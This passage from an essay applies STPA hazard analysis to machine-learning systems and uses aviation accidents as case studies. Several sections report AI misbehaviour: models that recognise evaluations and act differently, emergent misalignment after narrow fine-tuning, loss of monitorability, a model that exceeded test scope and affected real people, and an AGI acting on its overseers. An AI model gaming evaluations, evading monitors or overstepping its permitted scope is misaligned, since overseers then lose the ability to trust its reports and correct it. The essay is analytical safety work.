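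In the essay, Byrnes had already answered the similar objection that an AGI only needs to know what it must not do, such as break the law. He says nobody can yet ensure that an AI will obey even a prohibition, the way engineers can ensure that a bridge will stand. He argues that an AI following only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that follows their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. He therefore sees no use for Achiam's hundreds of pages.

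Byrnes is too quick to dismiss the long document, which can settle questions that a one-line rule leaves open. For instance, decent people disagree about how much a medical assistant should tell a stranger about lethal doses, and a developer may want one answer for all its users. Another commenter says AI companies already write enormous specifications of this kind, covering topics from medical advice to bioweapons. But Byrnes is right that such a document does not make a model follow it.

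How far his answer affects STPA depends on what enforces the constraint. An insulin pump that refuses to inject below a certain blood sugar reading does not rely on the model to obey the letter or the spirit of a constraint. A third commenter proposes a similar safeguard for an AGI, a switch that is isolated from any network and cuts the power to the AGI's data centre. Engineers could build and test such a switch without predicting anything about the AI's plans. However, somebody would have to know when to use it, and Byrnes expects these AIs to make decisions at a scale and speed that people can't follow. The operators would then have a reliable control action but lack the feedback needed to use it. Where no outside check can recognise the danger, the model itself has to enforce the constraint, and his answer does apply to STPA.

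He also argues that tests will not resemble use, which is the problem of distribution shift. A commenter suggested making a language model succeed 99.99% of the time at narrow tasks, and Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry, indoor track. The car might work 99.99% of the time there, but only 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. Suppose that it works 10% of the time in such conditions, and that just 1% of its trips involve them. It then fails on

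99% × 0.01% + 1% × 90% ≈ 0.91%

of all trips, about 90 times as often as the track tests suggested. More laps of the track would not reveal this. Nor does Byrnes think it would help to introduce more capable AI gradually. If engineers fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they learn little about its safety by first testing one a tenth as powerful.

STPA's search for hazards does not depend on such tests, because analysts can do it from a written concept before anyone builds the system. They could ask what would happen in the rain even if every test had taken place indoors. But once they require the car to stay under control on a wet road, somebody has to show that it does, either by testing it on wet roads or by understanding it well enough to predict how it will handle them. Byrnes thinks that for an AGI with a real chance to seize power, a safe and realistic test is impossible and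 the understanding does not yet exist. Neither STPA nor any other method of hazard analysis can solve this problem.

Present-day systems are an easier case in one respect, because many of their mistakes are survivable and developers can correct them. Byrnes does not expect the AGI he describes to be a language model. But language models already present a milder form of the difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that nobody can test a model exhaustively, and Byrnes notes that despite years of work, every language model so far can still be prompted to break its rules.

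Another reply to Byrnes, drawn from reliability engineering, is that a company would run a whole data centre of AGIs, so if 99.9% of them behaved well, engineers could use redundancy to make the whole system dependable. But copies of one model share the same flaws, and redundancy does little to correct those.

### Parts that change together

An analyst who draws a model as one box also assumes that the box stays much the same while other things change. Engineers who run machine learning systems have long known that it often doesn't. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper from Google, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of training data can have the same effect.

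A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model estimates an infant's temperature from two probes, A and B, whose random errors are independent. Training finds the most accurate weighting of the two, which gives probe A a weight of

(1/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)

where σ is the typical size of each probe's error. If both are equally accurate, each gets a weight of 1/2. The hospital then replaces probe A with a cheaper one whose errors are twice as large, and the developers retrain the model. Probe A's weight falls to

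(1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5

and probe B's rises to 4/5. Nobody has touched probe B. But if it slips and reads 1 °C too low, the estimate now drops by 0.8 °C, where it used to drop by 0.5 °C. An analysis of what happens when probe B slips went out of date when somebody replaced probe A.

With two inputs, an engineer can work this out on paper. A large model has far too many inputs and settings for that, so the only practical way to learn what a change has done is to test the model again. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping models separate where possible and watching for changes in their predictions. They also warn about other programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, a program that plans hospital beds might read the sepsis score and start planning badly after the developers improve the sepsis model. The control structure would have no arrow for this connection,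 because the people who drew it didn't know about it.

Training a language model on a narrow task can alter its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

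They also trained a copy on examples where the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not change in the same way, even though the code it learned to write was equally insecure. The effect depended on what the request implied about the assistant's behaviour, so an engineer who inspected only the code would have had no reason to expect different results. Changes can also spread unexpectedly without such unusual data. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

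A valve has a stable boundary in two senses. Its connections stay where they are, and its behaviour does not change when a supplier alters another product. A language model's boundary is stable in the first sense, since it still takes in text and produces text, but its behaviour may change whenever its developers retrain it. A hospital that buys access to the model may not learn of the change.

Retraining a model affects some steps of STPA more than others. Retraining a sepsis model doesn't change the losses the hospital wants to avoid, or the fact that missing an infant's infection is dangerous. The first three steps can therefore remain valid after an update, unless it gives the system new abilities or the staff start to use it differently. The fourth step is more likely to need revision, because loss scenarios contain guesses about why the model would act unsafely. Retraining can immediately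 make those guesses out of date, along with any test results the hospital relied on to rule a scenario out.

Safety engineering already requires engineers to review changes before making them. They usually review only the parts that a change can affect, but entanglement in a neural network prevents them from limiting the review in this way. If a developer releases a new version every month, somebody has to revisit the loss scenarios and repeat the tests every month, even when the only announced change is better spelling. The analyst can reduce this work by freezing a version for critical uses. A frozen model is in one way more stable than a doctor or a pilot, because it does not forget its training or develop bad habits, although the patients and programs around it will still change.

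Analysts can also widen the boundary to include the training process, as Rismani and colleagues did. The developer is then a controller, choosing training data is a control action, and tests of the finished model provide feedback. This control loop depends on the quality of the tests.

### A component that acts on its controllers

Oliver Sourbut, of the Future of Life Foundation, points out that a capable AI may not stay at the bottom of a control structure. He recommends Leveson's approach, and started from one of her control structures when he modelled risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024. In his simplified diagram, society oversees companies, whose leaders oversee the development and monitoring of an AI agent. Because the agent can do a growing range of things, it could in principle act on any of these levels, either because someone directed it to or because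 its own objectives had gone wrong.

Sourbut divides the work of a controller into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and treats damage to any of them as a hazard. A company relies on its records to sense what its agents are doing, so its sensing is damaged if the records stop matching events. A regulator may have good information but too few staff to understand it. Society may understand a danger but have lost the economic or political power to act on it. One weakness can also lead to another. For example, if AI takes over much of a company's research, fewer people will be there to notice and report problems. Sourbut therefore describes losing control of AI as a process that unfolds over time, often through vicious cycles.

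Leveson's method already covers controllers who influence those above them, as when companies lobby their regulators or employees tell managers what they want to hear. But in most STPA analyses, the machinery at the bottom of the diagram does not act to influence its controllers. A reactor can give misleading readings, as at Three Mile Island, but those readings do not change because an inspector is watching. Sourbut says that a capable AI may make safety more like security, where engineers have to assume an opponent who adapts. The diagram can still show an AI influencing its controllers if the analyst adds arrows for influence that the designers did not intend and stops assuming that everything in the system stays at its official level.

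The feedback developers get can already be unreliable without the AI attacking anything. They learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and many models can now recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the developers' process model will be wrong, and they may release the AI because of that error.

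Some invented figures show how much information a tester could lose. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model behaves badly less than 0.6% of the time. But suppose that in 96% of the tests the model considered that it might be in a test, which leaves 20 where it did not. If those 20 are the only ones that say anything about real use, the upper limit becomes

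1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

This is the worst case, because it assumes that the other 480 tests are worthless. A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, and the 96% does not show how often suspicion changed its behaviour.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked for such changes in six models at OpenAI. They compared a safety test with similar situations in real use, in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or other obstacle while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what most people worry about, which is that models will behave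 better when they think someone is watching.

How the models interpreted the test seems to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings. In some attempts they instead treated it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the agent's material, and only 22.8% of those succeeded, presumably because a warning then looked like something to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen also varied the instructions. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. They caution that the test cases match real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

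The flight simulator with the breaking pedals had the same kind of fault, although its pilots did not mean to mislead anyone. In both cases, the test setting changed the behaviour the testers wanted to measure. Better feedback requires a more realistic setting or observation of real use. A flight simulator stays realistic once fixed, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

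The figures also suggest a hazard outside testing, which is that an agent may mistake real work for a test. According to Infobae, the models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use. In STPA, this mistake can be analysed as a controller acting on a wrong process model. One loss scenario would be that an agent finds a genuine warning, takes it for part of a test, and carries on.

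Feedback from tests can also be ambiguous when nothing has gone wrong. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines an incident AISI discovered in July 2026, in which models had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when the two organisations investigated. The technology site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models recognising the test. The two explanations have opposite implications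 for safety, and the good results alone don't show which is right.

Developers have other sources of feedback. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. These share a weakness that limits how well they can back one another up. All three use the reasoning that a model writes out, and more of that reasoning may now be happening without words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. AISI's follow-up in December found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

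An STPA analyst can respond by checking, for each feedback arrow in the diagram, whether the model could affect the information it carries. Doctors can detect an infection from a blood culture whatever the sepsis model does, and a pump's sugar reading does not pass through the dosing model. An agent's summary of its own work is much weaker evidence. For some uses of AI, the analyst will find enough independent feedback to control each hazard. A general assistant with access to a company's files, programs and staff may pose hazards for which no independent feedback exists, and drawing the diagram more carefully will not create any.

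## The view that the analysis applies once the use of the model is bounded

People who hold this view argue that hazard analysis needs a defined use. For example, an analyst can't draw the feedback arrows for a general assistant until somebody decides which files, programs and staff it may reach. They conclude that nobody can assess a general-purpose model in the abstract, but a hospital or a haulage company can assess what it plans to do with one.

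### Operational design domains

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles already limit their claims in this way. They state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they designed the vehicle for, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. An assessment for that domain does not cover city streets in snow.

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, proposed stating such domains for AI in general. Most auditors at the time tested a model's general properties without asking where people would use it. Khlaaf calls the risks of a general model "intractable" to evaluate this way, because it has too many possible uses. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular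 requirements rather than a generic vehicle.

Her description of a domain has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the possible route to harm, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in each combination of these. For example, by considering health care, training data and race together, they might identify the risk that a skin cancer classifier misses tumours on darker skin because too few of its training images show darker skin.

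Khlaaf's lists contain 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Even without the routes to harm, that makes

17 × 8 × 19 × 7 = 18,088

combinations. Choosing one field of application leaves 1,064. Many of those will be irrelevant to a given product, and a field such as health care is still much broader than a single use, so a real assessment can narrow the work further.

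A defined use also lets engineers write meaningful safety requirements. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car. The first is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The second is never to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could satisfy the first while violating the second. Writing the second requires knowing that the system will drive in traffic.

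Khlaaf names STPA among the methods assessors need to find hazards in the interactions between subsystems. Under her framework, assessors also rate how likely each hazard is, but she admits that nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI. Stating a model's domain of use therefore helps more with identifying hazards than with estimating how likely they are.

### Staying inside the domain

A safety assessment for dry motorways no longer applies if the car drives into fog. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) makes staying inside the domain a condition of any safety guarantee. Ideally, the car would have a detector that recognises when it has left the domain and stops it from continuing. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may take a camera and a learned model, which will sometimes be wrong. The engineers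 then face the same trade-off as the hospital with its sepsis alerts, because a detector that catches nearly every departure will also raise false alarms.

Surprises also occur inside the domain. The committee calls a setting an open world if new kinds of object keep appearing in it, as they do on public roads. A novelty detector compares each new object with what the network has learned, but a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the detector will treat it as familiar. The committee concludes that engineers cannot check the assumptions behind such detectors before deployment.

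Thomas Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, agrees that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. He starts with a defined domain and conventional safety engineering, then uses Leveson's idea of safety as control to deal with whatever the designers did not anticipate. The controllers are the organisations that build, operate and regulate the system, and novelty is one of the disturbances they have to correct for. They need to look for near misses and keep revising the design.

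Some near misses are hard to see in the data. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian who jumps out of its way. The car's records show that it kept its distance, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. He suggests using a causal model to work out what would have happened without the jump. Until such tools exist, the company needs another source of feedback, such as complaints from pedestrians.

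The National Academies committee also compares error rates. An image classifier that is wrong 5% of the time counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while safety standards can require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The two rates measure different things, since most misread images harm nobody, but the gap is so large that the committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

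### Simple guards around the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, respond to this gap by trusting the learned part as little as possible. They surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered programs, which they call guards, that check what the system is about to do and intervene if it would be unsafe.

Their reason for preferring simple programs comes from the limits of testing. Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it. If they treat every possible hourly failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will survive another *n* hours is

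(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1) ≈ 1/2

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test a system for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Knowing the design greatly shortens the testing. If inspection has made the engineers 95% confident that a program contains no faults, then after *n* hours without failure they can expect about 10*n* more. They can inspect a short conventional program closely enough to gain that confidence, but not a large neural network.

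Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman to show how testing can also mislead. A system with 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, fails about once in a million uses. So does a system with 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Fixing each fault as it appears would make the first system much safer but hardly change the second. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that AI models resemble the second system.

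Proponents' clearest example of a guard is a geofence. An AI may fly an unmanned aircraft in any way within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Engineers can verify both systems without knowing anything about the AI. Sometimes they can change how the whole system operates to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of running it in traffic.

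Guards are harder to build for a car on a public road, because the guard must locate the other road users. If it relies on the same learned perception system as the rest of the car, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. A simple collision detector can use its own radar, but it may only be able to brake hard. If the main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the detector will register an unidentified obstacle and brake hard, which could cause a rear-end collision.

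Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. In the car, the middle layer could use its own learned perception to spot the unidentified object earlier and change lanes, so the emergency brake is rarely needed. They also suggest dividing the domain into smaller ones, each with its own emergency guard. Radar and hard braking may suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs cameras with a longer range and a guard that reduces speed.

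The layers do not cover hazards that nobody designed them for. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and a collision detector does not stop a stationary car from blocking an ambulance. Engineers still need a hazard analysis to decide which layers to build.

### A drone in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a narrowly defined task with a learned controller. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest. The drone has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its package within 0.5 metres of the target. The hazards are that it comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

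On a conventional drone, separate modules handle navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance, so an analyst can examine each module's commands. The learned controller is a single network that turns sensor readings directly into actions, and no part of it issues a command to avoid an obstacle. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that a naive analysis would have to cover every combination of readings and actions, which quickly becomes intractable. A context table for only 20 readings, each sorted into 10 bands, would have 10²⁰ rows.

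This rules out only the most literal way of applying STPA, since Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start with a few broad commands. Senczyszyn and colleagues do much the same. They treat "obstacle avoidance" as one control action and apply the usual four categories to it: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. An analyst could have written all of this before anyone trained the network. The network makes it much harder to explain why the drone would do these things, and for that step the researchers used experiments instead of reasoning about a control structure.

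They first split the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the controller on the whole mission, so it could learn behaviour that spans several phases, and then tested it on each phase separately.

Splitting the mission into phases makes testing manageable but can hide interactions. The researchers identified the three phases from successful flights, and none covers recovery from an excessive manoeuvre, which is one of their hazards. Each obstacle test starts at a fixed distance from the obstacle, so the tests may not cover a drone that arrives too fast because of how it flew the previous phase. The phases also leave out the people involved, such as whoever decides that it is too windy to fly.

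The researchers then add disturbances and vary their strength step by step. Their full list includes noisy or delayed sensor readings, a partly blocked field of view, slow motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind. The published results cover wind and the layout of the trees. During these tests, they scored how far the drone intruded on the minimum distance with

penalty = −5 × (*d*ₘᵢₙ − *d*) / *d*ₘᵢₙ

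where *d* is its distance from the obstacle and *d*ₘᵢₙ is 0.25 metres. Passing at 10 centimetres scores −3, and touching the obstacle scores −5.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Obstacle avoidance runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees in place of one, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs even in still air.

The drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is too large to be due to chance, and tests in still air would not have revealed it. But each set of conditions had only 20 runs. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. At 4.5 metres per second, where one of the 20 runs failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%.

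Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of fixed size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This contradicts their own STPA hazard list, under which a drone closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle is already in a hazardous state. The drone came closer than that even with a single tree and no wind, though it did not crash.

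They traced most of the failures to the drone avoiding obstacles too strongly or too weakly, and revised the training to correct this. They added 3 million time steps at each wind level to the original 20 million, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The procedure then goes back through the phases and repeats the tests until the results are good enough. They have not yet reported how the retrained drone performed.

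Another project suggests that such retraining can help without solving the problem. Dietterich describes AdvSim, whose developers altered the movements of simulated vehicles to provoke collisions with a self-driving system, then retrained the system on those scenarios. Collisions became less frequent but still occurred in 17.7% of the test cases. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the rate in normal driving would be much lower.

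Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose the phases largely by hand, and that the tests can link failures to conditions such as wind but don't fully explain why the network fails. They also acknowledge that the tests can miss rare cases, take a lot of computing power, and depend on how well the simulation matches reality. Some of these limits matter less when the use is narrow. The drone's operator could measure the wind before each flight and refuse to launch above a set speed, without understanding the network. However, gusts in the forest may be stronger than at the launch pad.

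### Development and operation

The drone handled wind poorly partly because its training had included too little of it. An analyst might have noticed this earlier by including the developers in the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers on using STPA for systems with learned components and proposes a version called DeepSTPA, which extends the control loops into the model's development. Including too little wind in the training would then count as an unsafe control action. RL-STPA finds the omission when the simulated drone crashes, whereas an analyst using DeepSTPA could ask about wind before the training starts, but would still have to think of it.

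Amazon Robotics is working on a later stage of a system's life, its daily operation. Gianpiero Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), presented at an MIT workshop that March, applies STPA to a warehouse robot that carries goods among human workers at up to 2 metres per second. The robot's domain is an indoor warehouse with a fixed range of brightness and no more than 40 robots in a zone.

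Negri identifies nine unsafe control actions, and several of his scenarios involve no broken part. In one, 15 people and 8 other robots surround the robot. Every component meets its specification, but together they take 116 milliseconds to respond, and the robot is supposed to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. In another, 50 robots crowd into one area and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, this increases the distance the robot travels before reacting from about 4 centimetres to 36.

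Fifty robots exceed the domain's limit of 40, so enforcing the limit would help. In the scenario, though, the system was designed for 20, so the engineers would first have to settle which figure is right. A third scenario can happen entirely inside the domain. The warehouse lighting becomes bluer over three months, and the robot's perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without anyone noticing. The domain specifies how bright the light must be but not its colour, because a domain, like a context table, covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

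Negri's remedy is a runtime supervisor, a layer of software between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It monitors the system for unfamiliar inputs, falling accuracy, delays and failing sensors, and predicts what could go wrong next. The original design only allowed the robot to continue or make an emergency stop, but the supervisor can also slow it down. The supervisor resends any safety command the robot does not acknowledge and gives the operator live performance figures.

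The slides describe this proposal as still in development. In March, Amazon was working on the analysis and simulations but had not scheduled the first pilot, which is to use 10 robots for 30 days. One target is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. The supervisor is also more complicated than the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby trust most, because recognising unfamiliar input is an unsolved problem. A simpler guard could slow the robot whenever its laser scanner detected anything within two metres, whether or not it was a person. That would be easier to verify, but in a busy warehouse the robot would spend much of its time moving slowly.

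### Agents without a fixed domain

Companies sell general-purpose agents on the promise that they can do many jobs, unlike the drone and the warehouse robot, which each have one. A customer may want the same agent to answer email, repair software and book travel, and later to take on tasks nobody has thought of yet. Restricting the agent to a narrow domain would remove much of what the customer is paying for. Byrnes's point that nobody can specify in advance what AGI should do also applies, in a weaker form, to these products.

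Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection. The hazards of a general-purpose model depend on how people use it, so any protection built into the model has to work in every use, often without the information needed to do so. For example, when a user asks for an essay to be rewritten, the model may have no information that distinguishes someone writing in a second language from a student plagiarising.

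Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most harm happens in a particular deployment, and that the deployment's operator knows more about it. A medical advice service built on a general model does not need instructions on making chemical weapons, so its operator can block them. The operator can also anticipate many hazards by asking how a careless or malicious person would behave in the same job. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day users had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this. They ask developers of general models to let customers attach their own external guards, because guardrails inside a model rely on the same perception of the situation as the behaviour they are meant to check.

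The operator could also bound what an agent can affect instead of what it is for. The guard on a geofenced aircraft works without information about the purpose of the flight. Similarly, a company could let an agent attempt any task but deny it access to the payment system and give it a read-only copy of the customer database. Ordinary software can enforce these permissions, and an analyst can work out hazards from them. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, even if each permission seems harmless alone.

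This reply works for organisations willing to accept limits. It helps much less with an agent that has full access to its user's computer, accounts and contacts. Such an agent needs wide permissions to be useful, and a list of everything it could affect would be nearly endless. People who hold this view can only recommend selling a narrower product instead, and a developer whose competitors sell the unrestricted version may not listen.

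### Where the four views disagree

Once the model's use is defined, the analyst knows what to examine, but not how well the examination will work. The four views disagree about how well it will work, partly because they assume different facts. Perrow's theory implies that nobody could have foreseen some of the interactions behind accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, while Leveson's school thinks that analysts often could have. Even if the interactions are foreseeable, STPA may not reveal them, or may do so no better than cheaper methods. And if accidents with machine learning mostly start inside the model, an analysis of how the model interacts with the people and equipment around it will miss where most of them start, however narrow the use.

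## Whether interaction accidents could have been foreseen in aviation

Aviation accidents are a good test of whether people can foresee unsafe interactions, because investigators publish what each part of the system did and often what people knew beforehand. In three well-documented cases, most of the equipment worked as designed, but there was much more advance warning in some cases than in others.

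### A beacon with two names

On the clear but moonless night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived, according to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's page about the accident. The Colombian investigation report, Aeronautica Civil's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (1996), is named after the industry's term for a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground.

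Leveson tells the story in *Engineering a Safer World*. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which the paper chart identified as "R". A pilot typed R into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. The computer displayed a list of beacons that did not include Rozo. The pilot chose the first one, probably expecting the nearest beacon to be listed first, and the aircraft turned towards it.

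Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, quotes the contributing causes from the official report. The computer used a different naming convention from the charts. It also dropped all the intermediate points from the display when the crew selected a direct route, which removed feedback that might have exposed the mistake. The pilots left the speed brakes (panels that slow the aircraft) extended during their last attempt to climb.

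The computer and the chart followed different naming conventions, and the danger came from using them together. The official report mainly blamed the pilots, partly because they did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Leveson argues that the automation's design also contributed, and notes that a court later assigned the software's manufacturer 17% of the liability.

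It would have been tedious but not difficult to type every identifier on the charts into the computer and check which beacon came up. An analyst using STPA could also have asked how a pilot might come to believe that the aircraft was heading for Rozo when it wasn't. These checks are easy to suggest now, but before the crash an engineer would have had a great many names, displays and procedures to compare, and no obvious reason to start with the beacon identifiers. *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, made 17 recommendations to the FAA ten months after the accident. They show what people learned from the crash, which may be much more than they could have known before it.

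### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The NTSB published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019. It examines how Boeing had assessed the aircraft's safety and is based on the preliminary accident reports.

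The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

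The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one, so both accidents began with a faulty component. MCAS then responded to the false reading as its designers intended, more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once and had no tool for working out which mattered most. Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

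Boeing had identified the hazard that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified this hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, partly because of four assumptions about pilots that were all consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls. | The crews faced several other alerts at the same time, and their responses differed. |
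| Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength. | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. |
| Pilots will immediately trim the aircraft to relieve any extra force on the controls. | They did trim it, but not always fully, and MCAS undid their corrections. |
| Pilots will follow the emergency procedure they have memorised. | Neither accident crew began the procedure when MCAS first activated. |

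Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response regardless of the cause. But the cause also determined what else the pilots would see and hear, so the test omitted the most important interaction, between the stabiliser's movement and the other effects of the sensor fault.

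People had already recognised this weakness in general terms. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The study called for better ways to check assumptions about how people respond to failures. This warning came 16 years before the first crash and concerned safety assessments in general, so it could not have shown Boeing that MCAS was dangerous. JATR (2019), an international review of how the FAA had certified the MAX, describes MCAS as having evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and refers to a failure to address the possible unintended consequences. An analyst reviewing that change could have asked what else pilots would notice if the sensor failed. The question follows from STPA's fourth step, although a careful engineer using a fault tree could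 have asked it too.

After the first crash, the interaction was known and no longer had to be foreseen. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim and continued by hand. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the same switches and leave them off. This remedy still depended on pilots responding correctly. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the nose was already trimmed too far down. The flight data suggest that the trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

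The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to revisit every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure. Where pilots might respond differently, it wanted the manufacturers to change the design, procedures or training. It also recommended that the FAA warn foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for tools that help pilots identify the most urgent problem, and then require manufacturers to install them.

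### The collision near Washington

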